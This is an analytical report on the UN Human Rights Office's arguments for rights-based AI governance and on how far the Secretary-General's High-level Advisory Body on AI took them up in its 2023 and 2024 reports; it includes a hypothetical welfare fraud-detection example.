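# The UN Human Rights Office and the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI

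## The Advisory Body, the Human Rights Office and the record of their contact

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, or the Office) is the part of the UN Secretariat that promotes and protects human rights worldwide. Volker Türk headed it in 2023 and 2024. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a temporary group of 39 experts. Secretary-General António Guterres convened it in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024.

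In both reports the members treat human rights law as a foundation for governing AI, as the Office had urged all along. The Office had no seat on the Advisory Body, though, and the shared position alone does not show that it influenced the members. In the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members thanked "representatives of United Nations agencies and Secretariat personnel" but named nobody. Anyone who wants to know what the Office contributed has to piece it together from annexes, a survey, a set of slides and the Office's own accounts of its work.

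### What each body was for

The Office reports to the General Assembly and to the Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental forum on rights. In mid-2024 it had 88 field presences in 84 countries, according to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2024). AI was then a small part of its work, and it had come to the subject largely through privacy. At the Council's request, it held an online seminar on AI and privacy in May 2020 and published a report in September 2021. In the report, the Office called for a ban on AI applications incompatible with human rights law, and for a halt to the sale and use of high-risk systems until safeguards exist. It also runs the B-Tech Project, which works out how the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011, apply to technology companies. *Office of the United Nations High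 Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR)*, a profile on a website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has twenty entries under AI, though independent experts and committees produced several of them.

One of those entries traces back to the 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, in which the Secretary-General asked the Office to write guidance for the whole UN system on human rights due diligence (a continuing process of finding, preventing and answering for harm to people's rights) in its own use of digital technology. The same Roadmap contained the first proposal for an advisory body on AI, and the larger question of how to govern AI internationally went to that new group.

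The Advisory Body's terms of reference provided for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and academia, plus a member secretary. The Secretary-General chose the members from governments' nominations and a public call, and they served in a personal capacity. UN entities were not one of the four groups, but the list of members includes Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, evidently as the member secretary. His office, part of the UN Secretariat, also housed the Advisory Body's small secretariat, which donors funded from outside the UN's regular budget. The head of the Human Rights Office was not on the Advisory Body, and the Office's staff did not support its deliberations.

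The Office did have a claim on the members' attention. Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body was to avoid duplicating existing forums, respect current UN structures and "leverage existing platforms and partners, including UN entities". An argument that the world already has a body of human rights law, with committees and experts to apply it, fits that instruction rather well. But the instruction applied equally to UNESCO, ITU and dozens of other entities, and it gave none of them a vote on the text. The Advisory Body could consult the Office and then write what it liked. The final report represents only the members' views, and they called it "a majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in every point.

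### From the call for experts to the final report

The call for experts went out in August 2023. The initial plan was for up to 32 members, according to the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page. The call drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* slides, a draft overview of the process. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives over 2,000. The group held its first meeting, by video, on 27 October, with members from 33 countries.

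The Advisory Body worked quickly, meeting in New York on 7 and 8 December 2023 and publishing its interim report the same month. It met again in Geneva on 11–13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28–29 May, drafted the final report over the summer, and released it on 19 September. Three days later, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that incorporated several of the body's proposals.

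Most of the documented consultation took place between the two reports. The Advisory Body counted 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 expert participants, more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and more than 40 meetings and briefings across all regions. A United Nations press release gives the number of meetings and briefings as over 50, while the annex to the final report lists 47, the earliest on 5 January 2024. There were also two polls of experts, one on risks with around 350 respondents and one on opportunities with around 120.

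The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Interim Report* (2023) already contained guiding principle 5, that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter and international human rights law. The Office therefore cannot have introduced the principle through the 2024 consultations. At most, it helped to keep the principle in or give it more weight. If the Office helped shape the original principle, it must have done so in the first two months, or indirectly, through published work that any member could have read beforehand.

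### The channels open to the Office

The Office is named in only one channel of contact, a survey of 57 UN entities by the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, the forum chaired by the Secretary-General that aligns the work of the UN's agencies. The Advisory Body cites the survey in a footnote to its final report. The footnote gives the number of respondents as 44 but lists 45, including OHCHR. The Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), which draws on the survey, also gives the figure as 45.

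The footnote dates the survey to February 2024, but that looks like the date of the finished white paper. The Board saw an early analysis of the answers on 9 November 2023. The preliminary findings went to the Advisory Body's Co-Chairs, Carme Artigas and James Manyika, in December, the same month as the interim report. It is unclear whether the findings arrived in time to affect that report, or whether they included the Office's answer. Still, this is the only documented route by which anything from the Office could have reached the Advisory Body's leadership before the 2024 consultations.

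The route was indirect. An inter-agency working group of more than 40 entities, led by ITU and UNESCO, wrote the white paper after a request in October 2023 from the Board's two committees, on programmes and on management. The group sent the survey, interviewed ten of the entities and read the literature, including the interim report. It intended the white paper partly as a contribution from the whole UN system to the Advisory Body.

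The Office would have found little to object to in that contribution. The first general recommendation is to anchor AI governance within the UN system in international law, including human rights law. Another is to build on what UN entities already do. The working group also wanted guidance that would sort existing instruments, including human rights law, into a taxonomy for people who have to apply them to AI. But the first recommendation closely follows the wording of guiding principle 5, and its drafters had the interim report when they wrote it, so the UN system may well have borrowed from the Advisory Body. The text also combines answers from 45 entities, and readers cannot tell which parts reflect the Office's views.

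The final report includes a chart, taken from the white paper, of UN documents that bear on AI. It lists five treaties under the Office's name, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention against Torture. Since the white paper's list of instruments came from the survey, the Office probably submitted these five, perhaps among others. The chart lists none of the Office's own reports on AI, but it is only a selection, so their absence may not mean much.

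The white paper was also due for discussion in March 2024 at the 47th session of the High-level Committee on Programmes, one of the Board's two committees. The Advisory Body's list of engagements includes that session, dated 11 March, the day the Body's own Geneva meeting began. The session gave UN entities, many of which had helped produce the paper, a chance to tell the Advisory Body their views. But the list gives only a title, date and region for each event, so it doesn't show whether anyone from the Office attended or spoke.

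The published record also doesn't show whether the Office took part in the deep dive closest to its subject, "Rule of law, human rights and democracy", on 24 May 2024. An official of the Office would have been an obvious guest, but the Advisory Body published only the topics and dates of these sessions, not the participants. The session came late, as the last of the 19 in the annex (one more than the 18 in the main text), eight weeks after the first and four days before the members met in Singapore. It also had to cover three large subjects, while agriculture had two sessions and peace and security had three. Rights presumably came up elsewhere too, since children and gender each had a session of their own.

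Staff of the Office may also have answered the poll on AI risks that the Envoy's office ran in May 2024. Respondents answered for themselves, not their institutions, so any answers from staff would not have been the Office's official view.

UNESCO appears by name twice in the Advisory Body's list of 47 engagements, but neither the Office nor the Human Rights Council appears. The closest overlap is the AI for Good Global Summit of 29–31 May, which the Advisory Body counts as an engagement. OHCHR reports that it co-hosted a workshop on AI and human rights risk assessments that month, timed to coincide with the summit and a UN forum on the information society. People from both bodies may have talked there, but there is no record that they did.

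### The missing submission

Web searches for a submission or letter from the Office to the Advisory Body found nothing, and no briefing has come to light either. Comparable documents from other organisations are easy to find. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published its input on 31 March 2024 after the Envoy's office asked for comments on the interim report (OECD 2024). *Centring Human Rights in AI Global Governance* (2023), a submission from the Australian Human Rights Commission, Australia's national human rights institution, urged the Advisory Body to make human rights central to the global governance of AI. It is dated 2 October 2023, more than three weeks before the Advisory Body first met. This complicates any claim about the Office's influence, because the Advisory Body was receiving the same argument early and from elsewhere.

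The Office does not always keep such advice private. While the European Union was finalising the AI Act, its main law on the technology, Türk sent an open letter to the European Commission, Parliament and Council, with an annex of analysis and recommendations from the Office (*Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act*). A similar letter to the Advisory Body would have been consistent with that approach.

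The Office's absence does not prove much. None of the final report's seven annexes lists the organisations that wrote in, so the Office could have made one of the 250 submissions without any public record of it. The Office and the Envoy's office were also both part of the UN Secretariat, unlike the European Union and the OECD, and could have settled things by memo or telephone. However, the account of its digital work that the Office wrote for another UN process, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, is public. It lists the Office's privacy reports and advice on regulation in some detail.

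The Office's reporting on its own activities does not fill the gap in the record. In its account of January to June 2024, when the deep dives took place, OHCHR describes the B-Tech Project's work on generative AI and the May workshop. It also mentions a statement to a UN crime commission in Vienna that raised facial recognition and predictive policing. Neither passage mentions the Advisory Body.

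OHCHR's *Mapping report* (2024) is a more likely place for a mention of the Advisory Body. It surveys UN human rights work on new technologies, including AI, for the Human Rights Council. It covers the work of the Council, the Office, the committees that monitor the human rights treaties and the Council's independent experts, with "due consideration to related United Nations system-wide work", according to its summary. The summary does not name the Advisory Body. The Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024) records that Scott Campbell, a senior human rights officer, presented the report to the Council on 1–2 July, during its 56th session. By then the Advisory Body's deep dives were over and its members were drafting. The mapping report itself is dated 20 August 2024, eleven days before the deadline for the Advisory Body's final text.

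## The Office's case for human rights as the basis of AI governance

On 12 July 2023, more than three months before the Advisory Body first met, Volker Türk spoke about AI at a side event of the Human Rights Council's 53rd session. His speech, *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights* (Türk, 2023), contains most of the argument that the Office kept making while the Advisory Body worked. He described two schools of regulation. In one, developers largely assess and manage the risks of their own products, with few detailed rules. Türk thought this left a great deal to companies and opened large gaps in regulation. He preferred the other, in which human rights apply at every stage, from the choice of training data to the use of the finished system.

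Near the end, Türk suggested exploring an international advisory body for especially risky technologies, noting that the Secretary-General had already suggested one in connection with the Global Digital Compact. Türk envisioned it advising on how regulation could fit with human rights and the rule of law.

### Duties that states and companies already have

The Office starts from the view that states accepted the relevant duties long ago, mostly by ratifying treaties, and that these duties still apply when officials use software. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) gives the fullest legal reasoning. Under article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state must both respect and ensure the rights in the treaty. To respect them, a police force or benefits office must not violate anyone's rights with an AI system, whether it built the system or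 bought it. To ensure them, the state must pass laws and take other steps to protect people from companies and other private parties, so it has to regulate AI even if it uses none itself.

Many of these rights allow for limits, and much of the legal work is deciding when a limit is acceptable. For example, a state may interfere with privacy only under a law that sets out in detail when it may do so. The interference must serve a legitimate purpose, be necessary for that purpose and be proportionate to it. It must also be the least intrusive option available and leave the essence of the right intact. The state must protect everyone's privacy equally, whatever their race, sex, religion or other status.

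The Office argues that regulators should judge an AI system's risk by what it may do to people's rights. Türk made this case in his November 2023 open letter on the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk classes and puts stricter duties on "high-risk" ones. In the annex, the Office argued that the sorting should not be "exclusively technical or safety-oriented". A face-recognition camera can work as intended, with few errors, and still frighten people away from a demonstration. The Office also opposed a proposal to let companies decide that their own systems were not high-risk, because companies could then opt out of the stricter rules.

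Companies are not parties to the treaties, so the argument applies to them through the UN Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously. Under these principles, a company should respect all internationally recognised human rights in its own activities and business relationships, mainly through human rights due diligence.

Türk took this message to Silicon Valley in February 2024, between the Advisory Body's two reports. He met OpenAI, Meta and Google and told them that they already had obligations, regardless of any new regulation, according to Axios' *"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers* (2024). Ashar reports in *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* that Alex Walden, Google's global head of human rights, said at a Stanford event during the visit that many companies, including Google, applied the Guiding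 Principles. Google's easy agreement is a little worrying, because it suggests that a company can endorse the standard in public without changing much.

The Office did not think that due diligence could rescue every product. In the July 2023 speech, Türk renewed its 2021 call for bans and suspensions, and the annex to the EU letter has specifics. The Office supported bans on systems that:

- use biometric data to categorise people by skin colour, gender or other protected characteristics
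- try to infer people's emotions
- predict which individuals will commit crimes
- scrape images indiscriminately to build face-recognition databases.

Its reasons for the last three were that such tools are deeply intrusive and often inaccurate, with little science behind them.

Türk asked for human rights impact assessments before, during and after the use of any AI that was not banned. He also wanted transparency, independent oversight and effective remedies, especially when the state uses AI. He said these measures should not wait for a new AI law, since data protection, competition and sectoral rules already applied. He warned against letting the industry write the rules, and cited social media as a lesson already learned.

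### What the Office wanted and what it got

The EU letter is a rare case where the Office's requests can be compared with a finished law. The Office sided with the European Parliament on several points, welcoming its strong position on biometric surveillance and its proposal for fundamental rights impact assessments. It opposed the Council of the European Union's plan to exempt AI for national security altogether, as well as exceptions for police and border control. It considered these the areas where people most needed safeguards.

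The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They cover untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time remote biometric identification by police, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The scraping ban matches what the Office wanted, but the emotion recognition ban is narrower, because the Office did not limit its support for a ban to workplaces and schools.

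The Office should not be credited even with the match, because the Parliament had taken up much of this position before Türk wrote. The letter reads partly as support for one side in a negotiation already under way. The Office's statements on UN governance of AI are likewise good evidence of what it wanted, but not of what it achieved. By July 2026, when governments met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue, a new UN forum on AI governance, the Office had not won over all UN member states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law in their statements.

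### An illustration: buying a fraud-detection system

A hypothetical case with invented numbers shows how the method works. A national welfare agency pays benefits to 500,000 people, 1% of whom are cheating. A company offers the agency a system that scores each claim for likely fraud. The system catches 80% of the cheats and flags 2% of honest claimants.

About seven in ten of the people the system flags have done nothing wrong. It correctly flags 4,000 of the 5,000 cheats, but it also flags 9,900 of the 495,000 honest people. The Office warned of this kind of problem in 2021, saying that large-scale use can greatly magnify the harm from seemingly small error rates. One of its examples was a false flag for welfare fraud.

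The system affects the right to privacy because it combines personal data to draw conclusions about people. If it flags some ethnic groups more often without good reason, it also affects the right to equality. If the agency stops payments after a flag, it affects claimants' right to social security, and they need a fair way to challenge the decision.

The system must then pass the privacy tests. A statute that merely requires the agency to "prevent fraud" would probably fail the legality test because it doesn't specify which data the agency may use or when. Protecting public money is clearly a legitimate purpose. Necessity is harder to establish, because the agency would have to show that the system finds fraud its ordinary checks miss and that it could not do nearly as well with less data. If tax records work almost as well alone as with phone locations, the agency must leave out the phone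 locations.

Proportionality depends heavily on what happens after the software flags someone. If a caseworker looks at the file and asks the claimant for a missing document, most of the 9,900 honest people are only inconvenienced. If the software suspends payments automatically, some of them can't pay the rent. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, but the second use would be very hard to justify.

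Due diligence should start before the agency signs anything. The agency would assess the likely effects on claimants, with claimants and outside experts taking part, and test the system separately on different groups. If the 2% average hid a 6% rate for recent immigrants, the agency would have to get the system fixed or not buy it. The contract should give independent auditors access to the model and its training data, and let the agency stop using the system without a penalty. After launch, the agency would keep checking the results, because both the claimants and the software will change.

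If the system still wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the agency owes a remedy, which means at least restoring the payments, paying the arrears and correcting the record. The agency can't pass this duty to its supplier. Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies* quotes the UN position that states acting as economic actors "remain the primary duty bearer". Businesses keep their own responsibility, and under the Guiding Principles a company's share depends on its part in the harm. A vendor that sold a model it knew to be biased contributed to the harm and should help repair it. If a vendor's only link to the harm is the contract, it should use its influence to stop the misuse but need not provide the remedy itself.

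This division often fails in practice. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes developers who pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. People may not know that AI played a part in a decision about them. The chair of the UN's Working Group on business and human rights, a panel of independent experts, called for shifting the burden of proof to AI providers, according to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). In the welfare case, the company would then have to prove that its model was sound, and a claimant with no access to the model would not have to prove that it was flawed.

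### The 2026 report on due diligence

The Office has since developed the argument in two reports to the Human Rights Council. The first, presented at the Council's 59th session in 2025, covers how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies, with a focus on AI, according to University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. The second, published on 18 June 2026, covers the duties of states, which the Office thought had received too little attention. Both came too late to influence the Advisory Body, which finished in September 2024, but the second shows where the Office saw gaps in its own case.

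The 2021 legal tests left a gap because they work best for one person and one interference. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the Office found in its 2026 report that AI also does harm that is group-based, systemic and cumulative. Mass surveillance can discourage whole groups from exercising their rights, even if no single member could prove much of an injury. As automated decisions become routine, officials can also find errors harder to detect and correct. An assessment that treats each system and each claimant separately could miss these harms, so the Office wants states to look for harm that builds up across groups and over time.

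Public procurement was another gap, because governments often buy AI from private companies under rules that may contain no binding human rights standards. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, the Office recommended independent impact assessments, contractual safeguards and continued monitoring. It also wanted public registries of the AI systems that governments use, publication of the impact assessments, and a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and have a human review them. The Office said supervisory authorities should be able to order independent audits of high-risk systems, and that excessive claims of trade secrecy should not prevent people from going to court. In the welfare example, a claimant could look up the system in the registry, read the assessment and demand that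 a person reconsider the decision.

The Office's position on bans also seems to have changed. In 2023, Türk's test was whether a system could operate in compliance with human rights law. In 2026, the Office told states to refrain from using AI, or to prohibit particular uses, wherever they cannot effectively reduce serious risks. It invoked the precautionary principle for law enforcement, border management, welfare and the military, so protection in these areas should not wait for full proof of harm. The 2026 test is broader because a state could fail it before anyone had shown that the system violates a right.

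It is unclear how much of this governments will carry out. Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council*, which covers the session that received the 2026 report, makes the general complaint that the Council keeps elaborating norms when the effort should go into applying existing ones at home. The complaint applies only partly here, because many of the Office's recommendations concern practical measures such as registries and audits. But the Office still depends on governments to pay for these measures and accept the scrutiny.

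### Companies, engineers and catastrophes

The most familiar objection to the Office's case is that human rights treaties bind states and not companies. Axios raised a version of it during Türk's visit to Silicon Valley, noting that the Guiding Principles are not binding. The Office answers that states must protect people from companies, so binding rules should come through national law. Türk also noted in November 2025 that courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies can be accountable for human rights abuses, according to Global Issues' *AI misuse and corporate influence present 'clear and present' challenge* (2025).

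This is a good answer where governments are willing to legislate, but the Office can do little more than tell an unwilling government that it is failing in its duty. The court cases concerned companies' operations, supply chains and environmental practices, so it is unclear how far they would help someone harmed by an AI model. Türk also backed the continuing negotiations on a binding treaty on business and human rights, which he would have less reason to do if the existing rules were enough.

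An engineer might instead complain that the law is too general to build anything with. The term "proportionate" sets no numerical limit, so the Covenant doesn't settle whether a 2% rate of false flags is acceptable. Even the rule against discrimination leaves choices open. If fraud is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect system can't give both groups the same rate of false flags, the same rate of missed fraud and the same share of correct flags all at once, so someone has to choose which of these matters most.

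The Office has tried to supply the missing detail. Staff of its B-Tech Project drew up a taxonomy of the human rights risks of generative AI. In UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, one of these staff members described human rights as "a clear framework" for companies and regulators. OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) covers the bodies that write technical standards, which turn general rules into specifications. The Office's annex to the EU letter called for more transparency and human rights expertise in these bodies, and for money for civil society groups that can't afford to take part.

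Standards seem the right place to look for an answer, since engineers in any field rarely work straight from a treaty. But the Office's case then depends on other people writing them. Until they do, human rights law gives an engineer good questions and a few firm prohibitions, but not a full specification. In the welfare case, applying it would still catch the 6% error rate for immigrants, which a purely technical review of average accuracy could miss.

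The hardest objection concerns harm that is diffuse or catastrophic. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, asks how adequate existing human rights law is for AI and how far it needs revision. He notes that this law has adapted before, citing the growing acceptance of a right to a clean environment. The Office's 2026 work on group-based and cumulative harm is a similar adaptation and partly answers the objection about diffuse harm.

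The Office's approach is less suited to catastrophic risk. In principle the law covers such risk, since states must protect the right to life, and a government that let a company build something likely to kill thousands of people would surely be failing in that duty. But the Office's method starts with identifiable people and ends with a remedy, which is not much use after a catastrophe. The method also gives no way to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to build. The EU's bans have the same limit. As The Next Web observes, they all concern how people apply AI to other people, and none restricts what a system may be capable of. In the 2023 speech and the EU letter, the Office concentrated on surveillance, policing, discrimination and public services, though Türk did mention lethal autonomous weapons. He did not call for international red lines on AI capabilities until September 2026,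 two years after the Advisory Body published its final report.

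## What the interim and final reports took up, and what they left out

The Advisory Body kept guiding principle 5 almost word for word in its final report but gave it far more weight, declaring that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance". But it left out some practical tools it had mentioned in the interim report, and it put off any form of international enforcement.

### Principle 5 and function 7 in the interim report

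In December 2023, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed five principles for the design of new institutions to govern AI:

1. Govern AI inclusively, by and for the benefit of all.
2. Govern it in the public interest.
3. Build AI governance in step with data governance, and promote data commons (pools of data for shared use).
4. Make governance universal and networked, and root it in collaboration between governments, companies and other groups.
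5. Anchor it in the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

The interim report explains principle 5 in only two paragraphs (55 and 56), and much of that explanation concerns the UN's own role. The members wrote that UN values offer "a robust foundation and compass" and that several UN agencies had already done important work on AI. They did not mention the Office anywhere in the report. They also did not explain what human rights law requires of a ministry that buys an AI system or a company that sells one.

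Two of the Office's preferred tools do appear elsewhere. Paragraph 62 cites human rights impact assessments by AI developers as one best practice worth spreading, and a diagram of governance tools includes human rights due diligence. Under principle 2, the members also wrote that self-regulation was not enough and that states must consistently enforce binding norms (paragraph 49), which is close to the Office's view that states have to protect people from companies.

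The interim report also lists seven functions for international institutions, arranged from soft to hard. The first is regular assessment of where AI is heading, and the seventh is compliance and accountability. For the seventh, the members could not rule out a need for binding rules and global enforcement (paragraph 73). As a milder option, they suggested that states could report on AI much as they report on human rights under the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's records at the Human Rights Council.

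Before the 2024 consultations started, the members already expected enforcement to come last. They allowed 6 to 12 months to set up scientific assessments, 24 to 36 months for work on new norms, and more than 36 months for enforcement or monitoring.

### Box 7 and the seven recommendations

In Box 7 of the final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI summarizes the feedback on its five principles. It reports that principle 5 drew the strongest support across all the groups it consulted: governments, civil society, the technical community, academia and companies. The box gives no figures, so readers can't tell how wide the margin was or how many governments took part. Principle 5 is also easy to support, because it mostly repeats commitments states have already made and contains no specific requirements for companies.

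The members called their commitment to human rights "cross-cutting" and applied it to all seven of their recommendations, but it is much less visible in the recommendations themselves.

| Recommendation | Human rights in its wording |
|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel on AI | None |
| 2. Twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance | Governments share practices that further "respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights" |
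| 3. AI standards exchange | None |
| 4. Capacity development network | Public officials learn to govern AI in ways that further the same three duties |
| 5. Global fund for AI | None |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Common standards on training data support "rights-based accountability across jurisdictions" |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | None |

"Fulfilment" means taking active steps to put rights into practice, beyond respecting and protecting them. But in recommendation 2, the whole phrase only describes practices that governments would discuss at meetings. Recommendation 4 might achieve more, because the members wanted human rights expertise throughout the network (paragraph 149), and an official with some training in human rights would be better placed to ask a supplier about, say, a welfare system's error rate for immigrants.

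The data framework proposed in the final report partly addresses criticism of the interim report. Respondents had complained that the interim report contained too little on how current training-data practices threaten rights (paragraph 142). The framework would include common standards on where training data comes from and how developers use it, but it would not create new data rights or "prescribe how existing rights apply internationally" (paragraph 175). The main question for the Office is how existing rights apply. Someone whose photographs a foreign company had scraped would still depend on national or regional data protection law.

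Paragraph 95 comes closest to the Office's own method. In it, the members wrote that international law, including human rights law, would give the scientific panel "a compass for defining pertinent risks". The Office had argued for much the same test of risk in its letter to the EU. The members asked for scientific expertise across disciplines and gave a steering committee the job of bringing in ethical considerations (paragraph 99). They did not ask for human rights lawyers on the panel, so it is unclear who would apply the law when defining risks.

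The members cited estimates that the world needs $350 million to $1 billion a year to build AI capacity, but they attached no human rights condition to the global fund's grants. This is the oddest gap, because such a condition would have been one of the few ways to give principle 5 some force.

The final report's proposals also omit human rights due diligence and general human rights impact assessments. The nearest thing is a call for child impact assessments in Box 5, which summarises ideas from the deep dives. The members did add a reference to the UN Guiding Principles, as experience the UN could draw on for corporate accountability and remedy (paragraph 79), and a footnote listing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and nine human rights treaties. The final report therefore refers to more human rights law than the interim report but contains less on how to apply it.

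### Where the Office appears in the final report

The Office went from no mentions in the interim report to several in the final one:

- **The policy dialogue.** In footnotes 5 and 29, which are nearly identical, the members suggest that the Office could contribute on "human rights accountability based on existing norms and mechanisms".
- **The AI office.** Paragraph lxii of the executive summary includes the Office among six UN bodies that could lend staff. The matching passage in the main text (paragraph 186) names no UN bodies.
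- **Technical standards.** The members wanted ITU and other standards organisations to lead an AI standards summit, and wrote that the Office and several others "should also be involved" (paragraph 121).
- **The UN system survey.** Footnote 17 includes the Office among the respondents, and figure 9, the chart of UN documents, has the five treaties under its name.
- **Citations.** Footnote 33 and a note to Box 10 cite the Office's 2023 report on human rights in technical standard-setting.

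The citations are the best evidence in either report that the Office's work reached the text. Footnote 33 cites the Office's report to support the claim in paragraph 115 that standard-setting processes do not integrate human rights considerations, which was the subject of the Office's report. Someone involved in the drafting evidently knew the document, perhaps a member, someone on the secretariat, or a guest at one of the two deep dives on standards in May 2024. Neither report cites the Office's better-known 2021 report on privacy.

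The final report names ITU and UNESCO, but not the Office, in two passages on supporting and coordinating AI work. They are its two examples of agencies that could support the scientific panel (paragraphs xxvi and 99). Box 15 describes a steering committee to speed up the UN's work on AI, with the new AI office, ITU, UNESCO and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, as its named leaders. Neither passage excludes the Office, since the agencies supporting the panel are only examples and the committee's leadership is open to "other relevant United Nations entities". The panel's working groups could also invite UN entities, and the report refers readers to figure 9, which includes the Office, for a list of candidates.

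The Office has no part in the data framework, which is more surprising, given its work on privacy. The members suggested the UN's trade law commission could start that process and pointed to relevant work by the UN's statistical, science and intellectual property bodies. Overall, they treated the Office as a source of human rights expertise and did not propose that it lead anything.

### Why the members stopped short of enforcement

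The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend a new international agency for AI, but the members decided against one for the time being (paragraph 194). According to the feedback, states would have to accept treaty obligations before any institution could monitor or enforce them (paragraph 50). The members also found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with such powers, and that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization" (paragraph 181). They focused instead on what the UN could realistically do within a year, with a small AI office to coordinate that work.

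Some of the people the advisory body consulted disagreed and wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth" (Box 7). The body's members also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge (paragraph 206).

Paragraphs 195 to 209 set out when the answer might change. The members looked at earlier institutions, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees that they will not build weapons. They thought the comparison had clear limits. Nuclear weapons depend on particular materials, largely under state control, while AI has a huge range of uses and companies hold much of the most powerful technology. The possible triggers for an agency include:

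- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the AI of 2024.

Once created, the agency could monitor AI that might cause grave breaches of human rights, verify that states meet their international obligations, and coordinate remedies after AI safety incidents (paragraph 209). It might also become essential for formalising red lines (paragraph 205).

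This arrangement fits poorly with a rights-based approach because the agency could deal with serious human rights abuses, but the triggers for creating it mostly concern loss of control. A welfare system that wrongly cut off thousands of families would not obviously meet any of these triggers, since it might be entirely under control and easy to trace to a ministry. The families would have to rely on national courts and regulators, or on existing UN human rights bodies.

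The Office could accept the decision against an agency, since it argues that states already have duties and need not wait for new institutions. But the decision does nothing about governments that ignore those duties. The members acknowledged this problem, writing that accountability and remedies were mostly absent and that "compliance rests on voluntarism" (paragraph 41). Yet under recommendation 2, states would share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily, and none of the seven recommendations would give an injured person anywhere to complain.

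The final report drops even the earlier comparison with the Universal Periodic Review. Its main example of peer review is now the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money-laundering (Box 16). The choice is reasonable because the Task Force puts real pressure on governments without a treaty, but the earlier comparison had linked AI to a process that already deals with human rights.

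### What civil society groups asked for

ARTICLE 19 (2023), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, sent its *Submission to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in September 2023, before the members had met. It asked for a human rights framework to be one of the "thematic pillars" of their work. The Advisory Body did something somewhat similar, with one of its five working groups dealing with norms and values, and one of its ten cross-cutting issues covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

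The seven recommendations include none of ARTICLE 19's more concrete requests. The group asked for public registration of high-risk AI systems, for users of these systems to publish human rights impact assessments before deployment, and for mechanisms for people to complain and obtain a remedy. It also wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and the use of biometrics to sort people by sensitive characteristics.

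The final report is weaker on biometrics than the interim one. In December 2023, the members noted that many jurisdictions considered police use of real-time biometric surveillance an unacceptable risk that violated privacy (interim report, paragraph 29). In Box 3 of the final report, they mentioned only "concerns" about surveillance and due process in policing and border control. They drew their clearest red line on military use, where they opposed relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously.

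Other groups responded to the interim report in the spring of 2024. The harshest criticism came from AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich. Its *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) called the seven functions "shockingly under-ambitious" because six of them relied on observation, soft law and self-regulation. It criticised function 7 as underdeveloped and factually flawed. The members had written that a regional effort for an AI treaty was "underway", although both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI were nearly finished.

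AlgorithmWatch accepted that a binding global treaty was not feasible for now. It asked the members to analyse existing binding laws and develop guidelines for adopting similar ones elsewhere. The final report does little to meet this request beyond suggesting that the AI office could keep a repository of governance examples, including legislation (paragraph 108). AlgorithmWatch also wanted less talk of existential threats and more attention to people whom AI harms today. The members said they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, though they kept superintelligence among their triggers for creating an agency.

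Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights organisation, followed the Office most closely. It cited the Office's 2021 report when it asked for impact assessments, the legal tests of necessity and proportionality, and bans on AI that cannot comply with human rights law. It also wanted the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration to become the first principle and to apply across all the others. The members adopted the idea of a cross-cutting commitment but left the principle in fifth place. Derechos Digitales also asked for UN human rights bodies to be strengthened and given a part in governing AI. The final report partly met the second request by mentioning the Office, but the members proposed no new powers or money for the human rights bodies.

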